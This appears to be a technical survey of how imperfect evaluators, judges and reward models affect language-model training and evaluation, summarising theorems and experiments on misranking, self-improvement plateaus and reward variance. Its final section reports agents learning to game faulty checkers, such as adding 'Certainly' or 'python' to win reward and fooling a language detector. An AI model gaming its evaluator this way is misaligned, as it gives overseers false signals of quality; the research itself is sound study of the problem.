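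As the number of sampled answers grows, later gains are hard to predict from early ones. The first gains come from discarding the lowest-scoring answers, while the limit depends on how the evaluator ranks the few answers at the top. Even if the ROC curve has the usual concave shape, the same early results could be followed by perfect accuracy or by no further gain. Dorner and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to one grade-school mathematics problem from the small model Qwen3-1.7B. Different evaluators performed almost identically when choosing among up to three answers, but diverged when there were more. Over the full GSM8K set of such problems, a 4-billion-parameter evaluator matched a 32-billion-parameter one when there were few answers to choose from, but fell behind when there were more.

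This ceiling is absent from Rad and colleagues' model, where accuracy rises to 100% whenever J is positive, because they make a different assumption about the evaluator's mistakes. They assume that the evaluator draws a new random verdict each time, so its mistakes average out over training. Dorner and colleagues assume that it gives every answer a fixed score, so a wrong answer with a top score keeps that score however often the agent produces it.

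Dorner and colleagues also prove that, when each answer has a fixed yes-or-no verdict, the best agent under a vanishingly small KL penalty produces the same mix of answers as filtering does. Longer training would therefore not take the agent past the ceiling. With no penalty, any mix of accepted answers earns full reward, even if all of them are wrong.

### Stronger agents make less visible mistakes

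The worked example assumed that a stronger agent's mistakes are harder to detect. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested this assumption by having 15 language models check one another's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, without an answer key. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. These percentages are true-negative rates, or 1 − f. If Qwen2.5-72B had accepted every correct answer, its J would have been 0.68 for the weaker agent and 0.17 for the stronger one; otherwise, J would have been lower.

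Zhou and colleagues compared the agents on problems where each had made at least one mistake, so stronger and weaker agents faced the same problems. A possible explanation is that weaker models often contradicted themselves or made other easily visible errors, while stronger models were more likely to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. Because the study compared separate models, it does not show directly how one agent's mistakes change during training.

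As a result, an evaluator often helps a weaker agent more. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 percentage points less accurate than the larger Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference was 2.5 points. When the agent was strong, a better evaluator did not help much more than a weak one. GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B each raised accuracy by at most about 10 points.

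Hard problems cause a different kind of mistake. Evaluators often worked out their own answer and compared it with the agent's, so they rejected correct answers when their own was wrong. Zhou and colleagues found that the evaluator had solved the problem incorrectly in 39% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems. More capable evaluators did only slightly better on these problems. In mathematics, the average of their true-positive and true-negative rates leveled off at around 0.65, which corresponds to a J of 0.3.

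Song and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024 with the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. The gap grew with the size of the evaluator and shrank with the size of the agent. Current models are far more capable, so these measurements are mainly of historical interest, but they show that checking can require considerable ability even when it is easy in principle. On 288 small Sudoku puzzles, Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% and gained another 17 percentage points by filtering its own attempts. The 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing, although a completed grid is easy to check.

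Song and colleagues found that the gap on trivia questions was close to zero for every model they tested, and concluded that checking a fact is about as hard as recalling it. In later work by Davidson and colleagues, models could verify facts that they could not yet recall, which suggests that this conclusion was too broad.

### Why self-improvement stalls

When a model evaluates its own answers, each round of training can shrink the gap that makes improvement possible. Song and colleagues trained Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on their own filtered answers to GSM8K. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every model size. The models still made mistakes but could no longer tell their wrong answers from their correct ones.

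The models also lost some correct answers. They became more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts but less likely to solve it within many. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognize correct answers that they rarely produced. Training would then have made those answers even rarer, and on some problems the models may have settled on a wrong answer.

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the slowdown with two equations. They measure ability by uncertainty, which is high when a model assigns its answer a low probability, so lower values are better. S is the model's uncertainty about a single attempt. V is its uncertainty about an answer that it has selected from several attempts, partly by scoring them itself. The gap is G = S − V, and training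 changes the two quantities as follows:

rate of change of S = −α(kG − b)

rate of change of V = −β(kG − b)

The constants α, β, k and b come from fitting the equations to training data. Sun and colleagues assume that α is larger than β, so the model improves faster at solving than at selecting. The gap therefore narrows, and as it narrows both kinds of improvement slow down. It approaches b/k exponentially, and S ends at

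S₀ − α/(α − β) × (G₀ − b/k),

where S₀ and G₀ are the starting values.

For example, let S start at 1.0 and V at 0.6, with α three times β. If b is zero, S falls by 0.6 and V by 0.2, and progress ends when both reach 0.4. If b/k is 0.1, progress ends earlier, with S at 0.55 and V at 0.45. The model could then still select answers better than its typical attempt, but further training would no longer improve that typical attempt.

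Sun and colleagues fitted these curves to ten rounds of training on mathematics problems, and for the small model Phi-4-mini the fit explained more than 90% of the variation. The model's accuracy on the training problems rose from 30% to 45% for the MATH dataset and from 73% to 89% for GSM8K. The close fit supports the exponential shape more than the proposed cause, because many processes that level off would fit such a curve. A model can also become more certain of wrong answers, which would lower S without any real improvement.

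In the equations, a better evaluator widens the gap again. Sun and colleagues tried this by replacing some of the answers a model had selected with answers from the much larger DeepSeek-V3. Compared with self-improvement alone, accuracy on MATH rose by 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 points for Llama-3.2-3B. On GSM8K, it rose by 0.1 points for Phi-4-mini and fell by 0.8 points for Llama. Adding DeepSeek-V3's answers at the start had made Llama's selected answers on GSM8K slightly less accurate, so the replacement gave no benefit there. It made little difference whether the new answers were added early, late or evenly throughout training.

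### Amplifying a weak agent step by step

An agent that almost never completes a task can still be useful if the evaluator is good enough. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) proves that a learned evaluator can make a weak agent much more reliable by checking each reasoning step before the agent continues.

Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the agent gets each step right 20% of the time. It would complete the whole solution about once in ten million attempts, too rarely for an evaluator that checks only finished solutions to help. If a perfect evaluator checks every step and the agent can try each one up to 30 times, the agent gets a given step right with probability 0.9988 and completes all ten with probability 0.988, using at most 300 tries.

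The theorem covers evaluators that learn and make mistakes, but it rests on several assumptions. At least one available agent must have some chance of producing a correct next step. The problem and the earlier steps must be enough to judge whether a step is correct, and the correct rule for judging must belong to a class of rules that the evaluator can learn. During training, either an expert must point out the first wrong step in each attempt, or each problem must come with a small, complete set of correct solutions. Guaranteeing progress requires further assumptions, because a valid step may not bring the solution any closer.

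If the evaluator rejects a correct step, the agent can try again, and at worst the system gives no answer, but if it accepts a wrong step, the agent builds on the error. Balcan and colleagues show that the rate of wrong solutions therefore depends on how often the evaluator accepts wrong steps, and they let the developer set a separate limit on these mistakes. Their evaluator learns from the partial solutions that its own verdicts lead to. They prove that an evaluator that learns only from solutions checked by an expert can accept many more wrong steps, because its mistakes may lead the agent into situations that were almost absent from the training data.

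The proof concerns a weak agent and an evaluator working together at the time of use, with the agent's parameters fixed. The improvement also depends on outside information, either the expert's corrections or the correct solutions. The proof therefore does not contradict the finding that a model stops improving when it has only its own judgment to learn from.

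## Why a judge weaker than the agent misranks improvements

After training an agent, a developer has to find out whether the new version is better than the old one. Because expert labels are expensive, the developer may instead have a judge grade both versions, then keep the one with the higher score. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) studied how well this works when the new version may already be better than the judge.

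### How a better agent gets a lower score

Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions and no answer key. The judge answers every question itself and marks an agent's answer correct if the two match. The judge is right on 80 questions. Agent A is right on the same 80 and on 5 more, so its real accuracy is 85%.

Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and agent A answers those 80 and 5 more correctly. The judge is wrong on the 5 extra questions, so it marks A's correct answers as mistakes. A and the judge are both wrong on the other 15. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so they give the same one, and the judge marks it correct. A's score is therefore 80 + 15 = 95. Agent B is right on the judge's 80 questions and on 10 more. B and the judge are both wrong on the remaining 10, so B's score is 80 + 10 = 90.

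| | Real accuracy | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the judge | 80% | 100% |
| Agent A | 85% | 95% |
| Agent B | 90% | 90% |
| A perfect agent | 100% | 80% |

In general,

score = judge's accuracy + 1 − agent's accuracy,

so each further question that the agent gets right costs it a point. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reverses the order of any set of yes-or-no classifiers that are strictly better than the judge, meaning that they are right wherever the judge is right. Real models don't fit that description exactly, but earlier work by Mania and Sra found that a better classifier is mostly right where a worse one is.

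The reversal comes from shared mistakes, and low accuracy alone would not cause it. If A and B made their mistakes independently of the judge's, they would score 71% and 74%, which is the right order. Dorner and colleagues demonstrated that an inaccurate judge can still rank well, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Their artificial judge gave the correct answer 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one at random, and it ranked the models almost perfectly. Llama-3 70B answers 79% of MMLU correctly, but as a judge it put the ten strongest models of mid-2024 badly out of order, though it did not fully reverse them.

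Language models do share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. At that rate, A would gain 9 points from its 15 mistakes and B would gain 6 from its 10, so A would still lead by 89 to 86. When Kim and colleagues used leading models as judges, each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself and understated that of stronger ones. More accurate models also had more mistakes in common, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy.

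### What a high agreement rate leaves open

Developers often defend a judge by reporting how often its verdicts agree with those of experts. For ranking, the number that matters is the judge's bias, the difference between the score it gives an agent and the agent's real accuracy. With p for the agent's accuracy, t for the judge's true-positive rate and f for its false-positive rate,

bias = (1 − p)f − p(1 − t).

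Wrongly accepted answers raise the score and wrongly rejected ones lower it. If the judge is right about a fraction r of the answers, it is wrong about 1 − r of them, but r doesn't determine how many mistakes are of each kind. The bias in the score can be anywhere from −(1 − r), if every mistake is a wrongful rejection, to +(1 − r), if every mistake is a wrongful acceptance.

A judge's bias can change the ranking of agents only if it differs between them. Suppose a judge with 95% agreement makes only wrongful acceptances on one agent and only wrongful rejections on another. If the agents' real accuracies are 80% and 88%, their scores are 85% and 83%, so the worse agent ranks higher. If we know only the agreement rate r, the ranking is guaranteed to be correct only when their real accuracies differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is ten points here. Leading models often differ by one or two points,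 so guaranteeing their order would require agreement above 99% for each of them. On MT-Bench, a test in which experts compare the responses of two chatbots, judges agreed with the experts 85% of the time, which guarantees the order only of models more than 30 points apart.

These are worst cases, and a judge's mistakes may cancel out. But even an unbiased judge with a high agreement rate can have a J of zero.

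### Removing the bias with a few trusted labels

Grading more answers with the same judge makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the judge's bias. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared Claude 4 with other models and computed 90% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value nine times in ten. Intervals computed from uncorrected verdicts contained it almost always in some comparisons and never in others. They never contained it in the comparison with Qwen3-235B, even with GPT-5.2 as the judge.

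Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method, corrects the estimate with a small random sample of trusted labels. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of 10,000 answers. An expert checks 200 others and finds 85% of them correct, while the judge accepts 94% of the same 200. The estimate is

expert's average + λ × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the small set).

With λ = 1, this gives 85% + (95% − 94%) = 86%. The judge's bias cancels because it affects both of the judge's averages equally. The remaining one-point difference suggests that the expert's sample was slightly harder than usual, so the estimate rises by a point. The weight λ sets how much of this difference to add. If the judge's verdicts are unrelated to the truth, the best weight is zero, and the estimate is just the expert's average.

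A more precise estimate is worth as much as extra trusted labels. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the method multiplies the value of each label by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between verdict and truth, which for yes-or-no verdicts is the Matthews coefficient. For the evaluator that graded a hundred answers in the earlier example, ρ is 0.59 and the factor is 1.54, so a measurement that would have taken 1,000 trusted labels takes about 650. On the harder problems, where its ρ drops to 0.41, the measurement takes about 830.

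Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better with the same data if the labeled answers are a random sample and the method uses only the verdicts and labels, not the questions' content.

### The factor-of-two limit

Their main theorem covers a judge that is right at least half the time, but no more often than the agent. In that case ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at best double the value of each trusted label. A job that needs 1,000 trusted labels without a judge still needs at least 500 with one, however many verdicts the judge supplies.

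Suppose the agent gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge makes 10 mistakes in grading them. The judge is most useful if all 10 mistakes are rejections of correct answers. It then rejects 20 answers, of which 10 are wrong and 10 are correct. Every answer it accepts is correct, but a rejected answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, and only an expert can tell which.

To quantify this, we replace each verdict with the probability that the answer is correct, which is 1 for the 80 accepted answers and 0.5 for the 20 rejected ones. The average squared error of these probabilities is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Without a judge, the best guess for every answer is 0.9, and the average squared error is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The judge therefore leaves 0.05/0.09, or 56%, of the uncertainty, and the job still needs about 556 of its 1,000 labels. By the same calculation, a judge can reduce the labels needed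 for an agent of accuracy p by a factor of at most 2p, which approaches two only as p approaches 1.

Shared mistakes make the saving much smaller. For yes-or-no classifiers that are strictly better than the judge, using the judge reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of at most 1.125, so at least 889 of every 1,000 labels are still needed. For agent A in the first example, the judge would save about nine labels out of 1,000.

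A judge that is better than the agent can save more labels, though the limit on savings rises only gradually as the judge improves. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the agent, it can reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of at most 2/ε. If the judge makes half as many mistakes, that factor is 4, so a job that would otherwise need 1,000 labels could need as few as 250.

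They measured ρ on existing benchmarks and computed the largest factor it allows, to see how much of this saving real judges offer. On MMLU, the factor stayed below two, and often far below, except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama-2 7B. It was below two even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama-3 70B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 replaced the experts, the factor came close to two for some of the six models but never reached it.

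A judge can also give a probability instead of a verdict. When Llama-3.1 405B did this on MMLU, the factor rose for every agent. It slightly exceeded two for Llama-3 70B but stayed below two for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was stronger than the judge. For graded scores like these, the theorem covers only prediction-powered inference, so it doesn't rule out that another method could do better.

When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, splitting MMLU into its 57 subjects left the factor below two in every one, even though a judge that is weaker overall can still be stronger in some subjects. The theorem does not cover more selective ways of choosing what to label. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a method for one such case, in which earlier human preferences determine which models people compare next. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*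 (2026) recommends using the judge's scores to organize a simple human sample, and adding further corrections only if they improve the result enough to justify their full cost.

### When the judge can do better than its own answers

The limit applies only if the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the agent answers correctly. This is a natural assumption for yes-or-no questions, where grading an answer amounts to answering the question. But a judge that reads a worked solution may find a false step in a proof it could not have written, so its agreement rate can exceed the agent's accuracy.

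In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians grade all 1,860 steps of 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written to recent olympiad problems. When the three models graded their own solutions, the share of steps they graded correctly was usually higher than the share they had written correctly. This is only mildly encouraging, because a model that accepted every step would have made the two shares equal.

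GPT-5's results are stronger evidence. When it judged whether whole solutions were correct, its true-positive and true-negative rates averaged 89.7%, which corresponds to a J of 0.79. If an agent gets half of its proofs right, a judge with that J multiplies the value of trusted labels by at least 2.7, according to another formula from Dorner and colleagues. But if the agent gets 95% of its proofs right and the judge's error rates don't improve, the judge makes more mistakes than the agent and the factor-of-two limit applies again.

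Weak judges gained little from seeing the steps. Llama-3.3 70B had a J of only 0.14 on whole solutions, and the weaker models generally accepted nearly every step. The judges' ranking roughly matched their ability to solve such problems, so Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking may require some solving ability. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) also found that models that solve more problems generally verify better, and that models often favor solutions resembling their own reasoning. Stronger models were less effective than weaker ones at checking their own work, but more effective at checking the work of other model families.

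Another way to overcome this limit is to give the judge the correct answer. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had analysts label 1,200 responses to questions in mathematics, reasoning and finance. GPT-4o's agreement score with the analysts was 0.46 on questions it could answer itself and 0.21 on those it could not. Including a correct human-written answer in the prompt raised the score on the questions it could not answer to 0.67. With good reference answers, the small model Qwen-2.5 7B agreed with the analysts more than GPT-4o did when given model-written references. Someone still has to write the reference answers, but they can be reused for every later version of the agent.

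### From measuring agents to choosing between them

The theorems describe how well a judge can measure a finished agent, so their implications for training have to be inferred. A developer who trained agents A and B and kept the one with the higher score would keep A, the worse one. Using the judge's verdicts as rewards could do more damage. An agent earns full reward by giving the judge's answer to every question, so training could lower B's accuracy from 90% towards the judge's 80%. The judge's J on B's answers is −0.11, and in the model of Rad and colleagues, training with a negative J makes an agent worse.

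That argument holds only if the judge and the agent share mistakes. If the judge's mistakes are random, J is positive and the agent can learn from a judge much less accurate than itself. This is consistent with the factor-of-two limit, which applies to the number of labels needed to measure an agent, not to how much the agent can learn. A weak judge may therefore improve an agent even when its labels can't confirm the improvement, which is a reason to test each new version on trusted data before accepting it.

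Such tests can require many labels when the improvement is small. A developer needs about 6,900 trusted labels for each version to detect a rise from 90% to 91% at two standard errors, if each version is tested on a separate random sample of questions. A judge no more accurate than the agents could reduce this to about 3,800 at best. Testing both versions on the same questions can help, because some of the error cancels in the difference. Dorner and colleagues derive the best weights for such a comparison, but warn that using different weights for different pairs can produce a circular ranking, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

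## Why an accurate evaluator can still teach slowly

Developers usually compare reward models by ranking accuracy, the share of output pairs that a reward model puts in the right order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still train an agent extremely slowly. The speed of training depends on how far apart the scores are, which ranking accuracy does not measure.

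### Ranking and spread

Suppose an agent answers a prompt in four ways, each 25% of the time, and two evaluators score the answers:

| | Worst answer | Second worst | Second best | Best answer | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow evaluator | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.000125 |
| Wide evaluator | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

Both evaluators have a ranking accuracy of 100%. They differ in reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over the outputs that this agent writes for a prompt:

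reward variance = average of (score − mean score)².

This equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two outputs sampled independently. It is 400 times larger for the wide evaluator.

Reward variance depends only on outputs that the agent actually writes. A judge may score gibberish far below fluent prose, but if the agent always writes fluently and the judge scores all fluent answers about the same, the variance is low.

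Multiplying the narrow evaluator's scores by 20 would give them the same spread as the wide evaluator's, so a fair comparison needs a common scale. Razin and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 500 prompts and divided each evaluator's scores by their standard deviation across all 5,000 answers. On this scale, the average reward variance is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which don't help an agent choose among its answers to a prompt.

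### Why low variance slows training

Training moves the agent's parameters in the direction that raises the average score fastest. In the simplest case, the agent has one adjustable number for each possible output, and raising that number makes the output more likely. The slope of the average score with respect to the number is

probability of the output × (its score − mean score).

For the best answer in the example, the slope is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 with the wide evaluator and 0.25 × 0.015 = 0.00375 with the narrow one. An output with an unusually high score still has a small slope if the agent's probability of writing it is close to zero. All the slopes are therefore small when reward variance is low.

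This would matter less if the slopes soon became steeper. Razin and colleagues prove that they can't do so quickly, because low variance also shrinks the higher derivatives, which determine how fast the slopes change. Their first theorem states that the time needed to raise average quality by a fixed amount is at least

constant × (reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the variance is the average over the training prompts at the start of training. The theorem holds with or without a KL penalty. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. For the two evaluators above, the minimum differs by a factor of about 7.

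The theorem gives only a minimum training time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning. The constant also shrinks with the square of the maximum output length, so the minimum is very low for long outputs. The theorem is more useful for showing how training time depends on variance than for predicting the length of a run.

The second theorem shows that for any starting agent, there is a perfectly accurate evaluator that takes arbitrarily long to improve it, and an almost completely inaccurate one that improves it quickly. The inaccurate evaluator gives one good output a much higher score than everything else and ranks the other outputs in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible outputs, it ranks only 0.2% of pairs correctly. Training still succeeds because the agent becomes more likely to write the good output. If the agent initially writes that output with probability p, training takes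 time at most proportional to 1/p.

This is an extreme case, and it doesn't mean accuracy is harmful. A more general version of the theorem shows that at almost any level of accuracy, some evaluators train the agent quickly and others slowly. Accurate evaluators are also usually less prone to reward hacking in long runs.

According to the third theorem, the evaluator that is better for one agent can be worse for another. Suppose a problem has an algebraic and a geometric solution, and one evaluator rewards only the algebraic solution while a second rewards only the geometric one. An agent that often writes the algebraic solution and almost never the geometric one will learn quickly from the first evaluator and very slowly from the second. The reverse is true for an agent with the opposite habit, even if both agents start with the same average quality.

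All three theorems assume that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few samples. The first theorem covers networks that write one word at a time, but the second and third assume a "tabular" agent, which has a separate adjustable number for every output, as in the slope formula above. In a real network, outputs share these numbers, so reinforcing one answer also changes the probability of similar ones.

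Best-of-N sampling is unaffected because it uses only the order of the scores, so the narrow and wide evaluators would always select the same answer. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate evaluator is always optimal for this use.

### Slow and fast evaluators in practice

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and treated the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth. They also trained five new reward models on preferences that ArmoRM had labeled. Each used a different mix of comparisons between the agent's own outputs and comparisons from UltraFeedback, a fixed dataset of other models' outputs. They then built a perfectly accurate evaluator with low variance by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts. The table leaves out two of the five new reward models.

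| Evaluator | Reward variance | Accuracy on the agent's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, all data from the agent | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Reward model, half from the agent | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Reward model, none from the agent | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half of the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The shrunk version of ArmoRM raised real quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the new reward models even raised ArmoRM's score more than training on ArmoRM itself. But with longer training on a new reward model, real quality leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. Accurate evaluators also let the agent reach a given quality while staying closer to its starting point, as measured by KL divergence.

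After one epoch, the correlation between reward variance and the rise in real quality was 0.83. Accuracy on the agent's outputs had a correlation of −0.28 with that rise, partly because the comparison included an accurate evaluator that the researchers had deliberately designed to teach slowly. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. In three further experiments with a 1-billion-parameter agent, however, the correlation for variance was only 0.26 to 0.41, so variance alone is a much weaker predictor than the main experiment suggests.

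A second set of experiments used four public reward models. The table lists each model's score on RewardBench, a widely used test of ranking accuracy, and how much that model raised the real quality of four agents.

| Evaluator | RewardBench score | Pythia-1B | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.167 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
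| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 | 0.140 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | 0.131 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.094 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

RM-Tulu-V2-8B was the best evaluator for Llama-3.2-1B and, by a small margin, the worst for the Instruct version of the same model. High reward variance is not enough either. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every agent, and the scores it gave rose the most during training, but it was the least accurate evaluator. When it trained Pythia-2.8B, those scores rose by 0.583, while real quality rose by only 0.094. The agents tested had at most about 3 billion parameters and the evaluators at most 8 billion, so it is uncertain how well the results carry over to the largest models.

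### What GRPO changes

Most of these experiments used RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which removes the difference in spread. With one sample of each answer, the narrow and wide evaluators would both produce advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. The division would also cancel the thousandfold shrinking of ArmoRM's scores, apart from the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero. An agent that learns slowly from an evaluator under RLOO might therefore learn much faster from it under GRPO.

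Razin and colleagues did not test this directly because they used GRPO only with the public reward models. With GRPO, the best evaluator still depended on the agent. For Pythia-1B, GRM-Gemma-2-2B raised quality by 0.131, while GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which has a higher RewardBench score, raised it by 0.067. But RM-Tulu-V2-8B lost its lead on Llama-3.2-1B, where all four evaluators gave similar results.

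Dividing by the standard deviation cannot add information that the scores lack. If each evaluator's score for the same answer varied by about 0.02 from one reading to the next, this noise would often reorder the narrow evaluator's scores but rarely the wide evaluator's. GRPO would then reinforce the wrong order as strongly as the right one. Multiplying all scores by a constant has a similar drawback, because it amplifies the noise in the estimated gradient. When Razin and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments, the trends did not change.

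For yes-or-no verdicts, reward variance is a(1 − a), where a is the share of answers that the evaluator accepts. An evaluator that accepted answers by flipping a coin would have the highest possible variance, 0.25, but a J of zero. The agent would get large updates, but they would not improve it on average.

### Test accuracy and training results

Results from other kinds of evaluator also suggest that accuracy on a fixed test set poorly predicts how much an evaluator will improve an agent in training. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to decide whether an agent's final answer matches a reference answer. On mathematics questions, the 7-billion-parameter version was right 96.4% of the time, while Math-Verify, a rule-based checker, was right 86.7% of the time. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that using xVerify instead of Math-Verify as the reward improved the trained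 agent by only 0.8 points.

One likely reason is that an agent can learn to avoid some of a checker's mistakes. Math-Verify rejects some correct answers because it can't find or read them, and agents trained with it learned to put their answers in the marked box it looks for. The test set's answers come from 15 existing models, not from the agent in training, so it may count many errors that would disappear as the agent adapts. Better checking can still help. Gupta and Joshi cite two other systems that add a language model to a rule-based checker, with gains of 2.3 to 2.8 points.

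In another case, the less accurate evaluator trained the better agent on several tests. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) turned each instruction into a list of yes-or-no requirements. A judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored answers against each requirement, aided by small programs when code could check a requirement exactly. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, the checklist method ranked 88.5% of pairs correctly, while the reward models Skywork-27B and ArmoRM ranked 98.1% and 97.3% correctly. The checklist method also did much worse than both on safety.

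The researchers then used each evaluator to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On FollowBench, which tests whether a model satisfies every constraint in an instruction, the success rate rose from 71.4% to 75.3% with checklists but fell to 69.5% with Skywork and 70.4% with ArmoRM. Checklists also gave the best results on two other tests of following detailed instructions. Training with Skywork worked better for general requests, with a win rate of 41.5% on AlpacaEval compared with 37.1% for checklists.

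The spread of an evaluator's scores matters, but it must reflect quality. Without a checklist, the 72-billion-parameter judge gave 100 points both to a correct Spanish translation and to a garbled mixture of languages, so an agent could learn nothing from the comparison. With the checklist, it gave them 95.2 and 0. Skywork had the opposite problem, giving 33.1 and 8.0 to two acceptable sentences containing the word "dense", which the checklist judge scored almost equally.

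These results do not directly test the theory of reward variance. Viswanathan and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and they used the size of the score difference only to choose which pairs to keep. Checklists also measure the same skill as the tests they did best on, while RewardBench covers safety and other skills those tests leave out.

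### Measuring the evaluator on the current agent

Since the best evaluator depends on the agent, developers can't choose it from a general leaderboard. They can instead sample several answers per prompt from the agent they plan to train, measure the spread of each evaluator's scores, and compare its ranking of the answers with trusted labels. The evaluator that does best on this test may look worse on a leaderboard. In the Pythia-2.8B experiment, training the reward model only on the agent's own outputs doubled its reward variance and raised its accuracy on those outputs from 59% to 66%, but lowered its accuracy on UltraFeedback from 76% to 63%.

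A measurement of reward variance also goes out of date as the agent learns. If an evaluator accepts half of an agent's answers, the variance is 0.25. Once it accepts 99%, the variance is about 0.01, even though the evaluator has not changed. Harder prompts can raise the variance again if the evaluator rejects the agent's mistakes on them. If it consistently accepts those mistakes, developers need to replace the evaluator or update it as the agent changes.

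## What agents learn from an evaluator's mistakes

Training makes an agent produce more of whatever its evaluator accepts, including wrong answers. Two evaluators with the same error rate can therefore have very different effects, depending on whether the agent can learn to produce the outputs they misjudge.

### Three kinds of error

Random errors don't depend on what the agent wrote, so the evaluator's error rates stay the same throughout training. In this case, according to Rad and colleagues, the sign of J determines whether the agent improves.

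Systematic errors depend on the problem or on the output, and the agent can't influence some of them. For instance, an answer key may contain a wrong answer, but the agent's output can't add more. Gupta and Joshi report an extreme case in which Zhu and Kang used a model's own wrong answers as the key for every problem, and the agent ended 9 points lower on MATH-500. About 16% of these supposedly wrong answers were correct, which may have made the drop smaller.

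False positives are more dangerous when the agent can learn to trigger them, because they lead to reward hacking. If a judge approves nearly any answer that sounds confident, the agent learns to sound confident, and the judge's false-positive rate rises during training even though the judge has not changed.

### Planting errors in a perfect checker

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared these kinds of error in controlled experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly, and built specific mistakes into the checker. They used only the faulty scores for training but also recorded the correct ones. Each run lasted 500 steps, with 256 answers per step.

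The table shows how often the models solved new sums on one attempt.

| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
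| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2% at the sampling temperature used in training. Less random sampling alone raised the untrained Qwen model's score to 53.3%, so the 64.3% that it reached after training with the "Certainly" checker is a smaller improvement than it appears from the starting scores.

Random errors mostly delayed learning, though the agents did not always catch up within 500 steps. When the checker rejected a common format, the agents stopped using that format and then learned almost normally. Egashira and colleagues also tried a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English. It rejected almost all correct answers at first, but both models recovered, Qwen by learning to answer in Chinese and OLMo by learning to confuse the language detector. False negatives like these push the agent to change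 how it writes, but it still has to be right to earn a reward.

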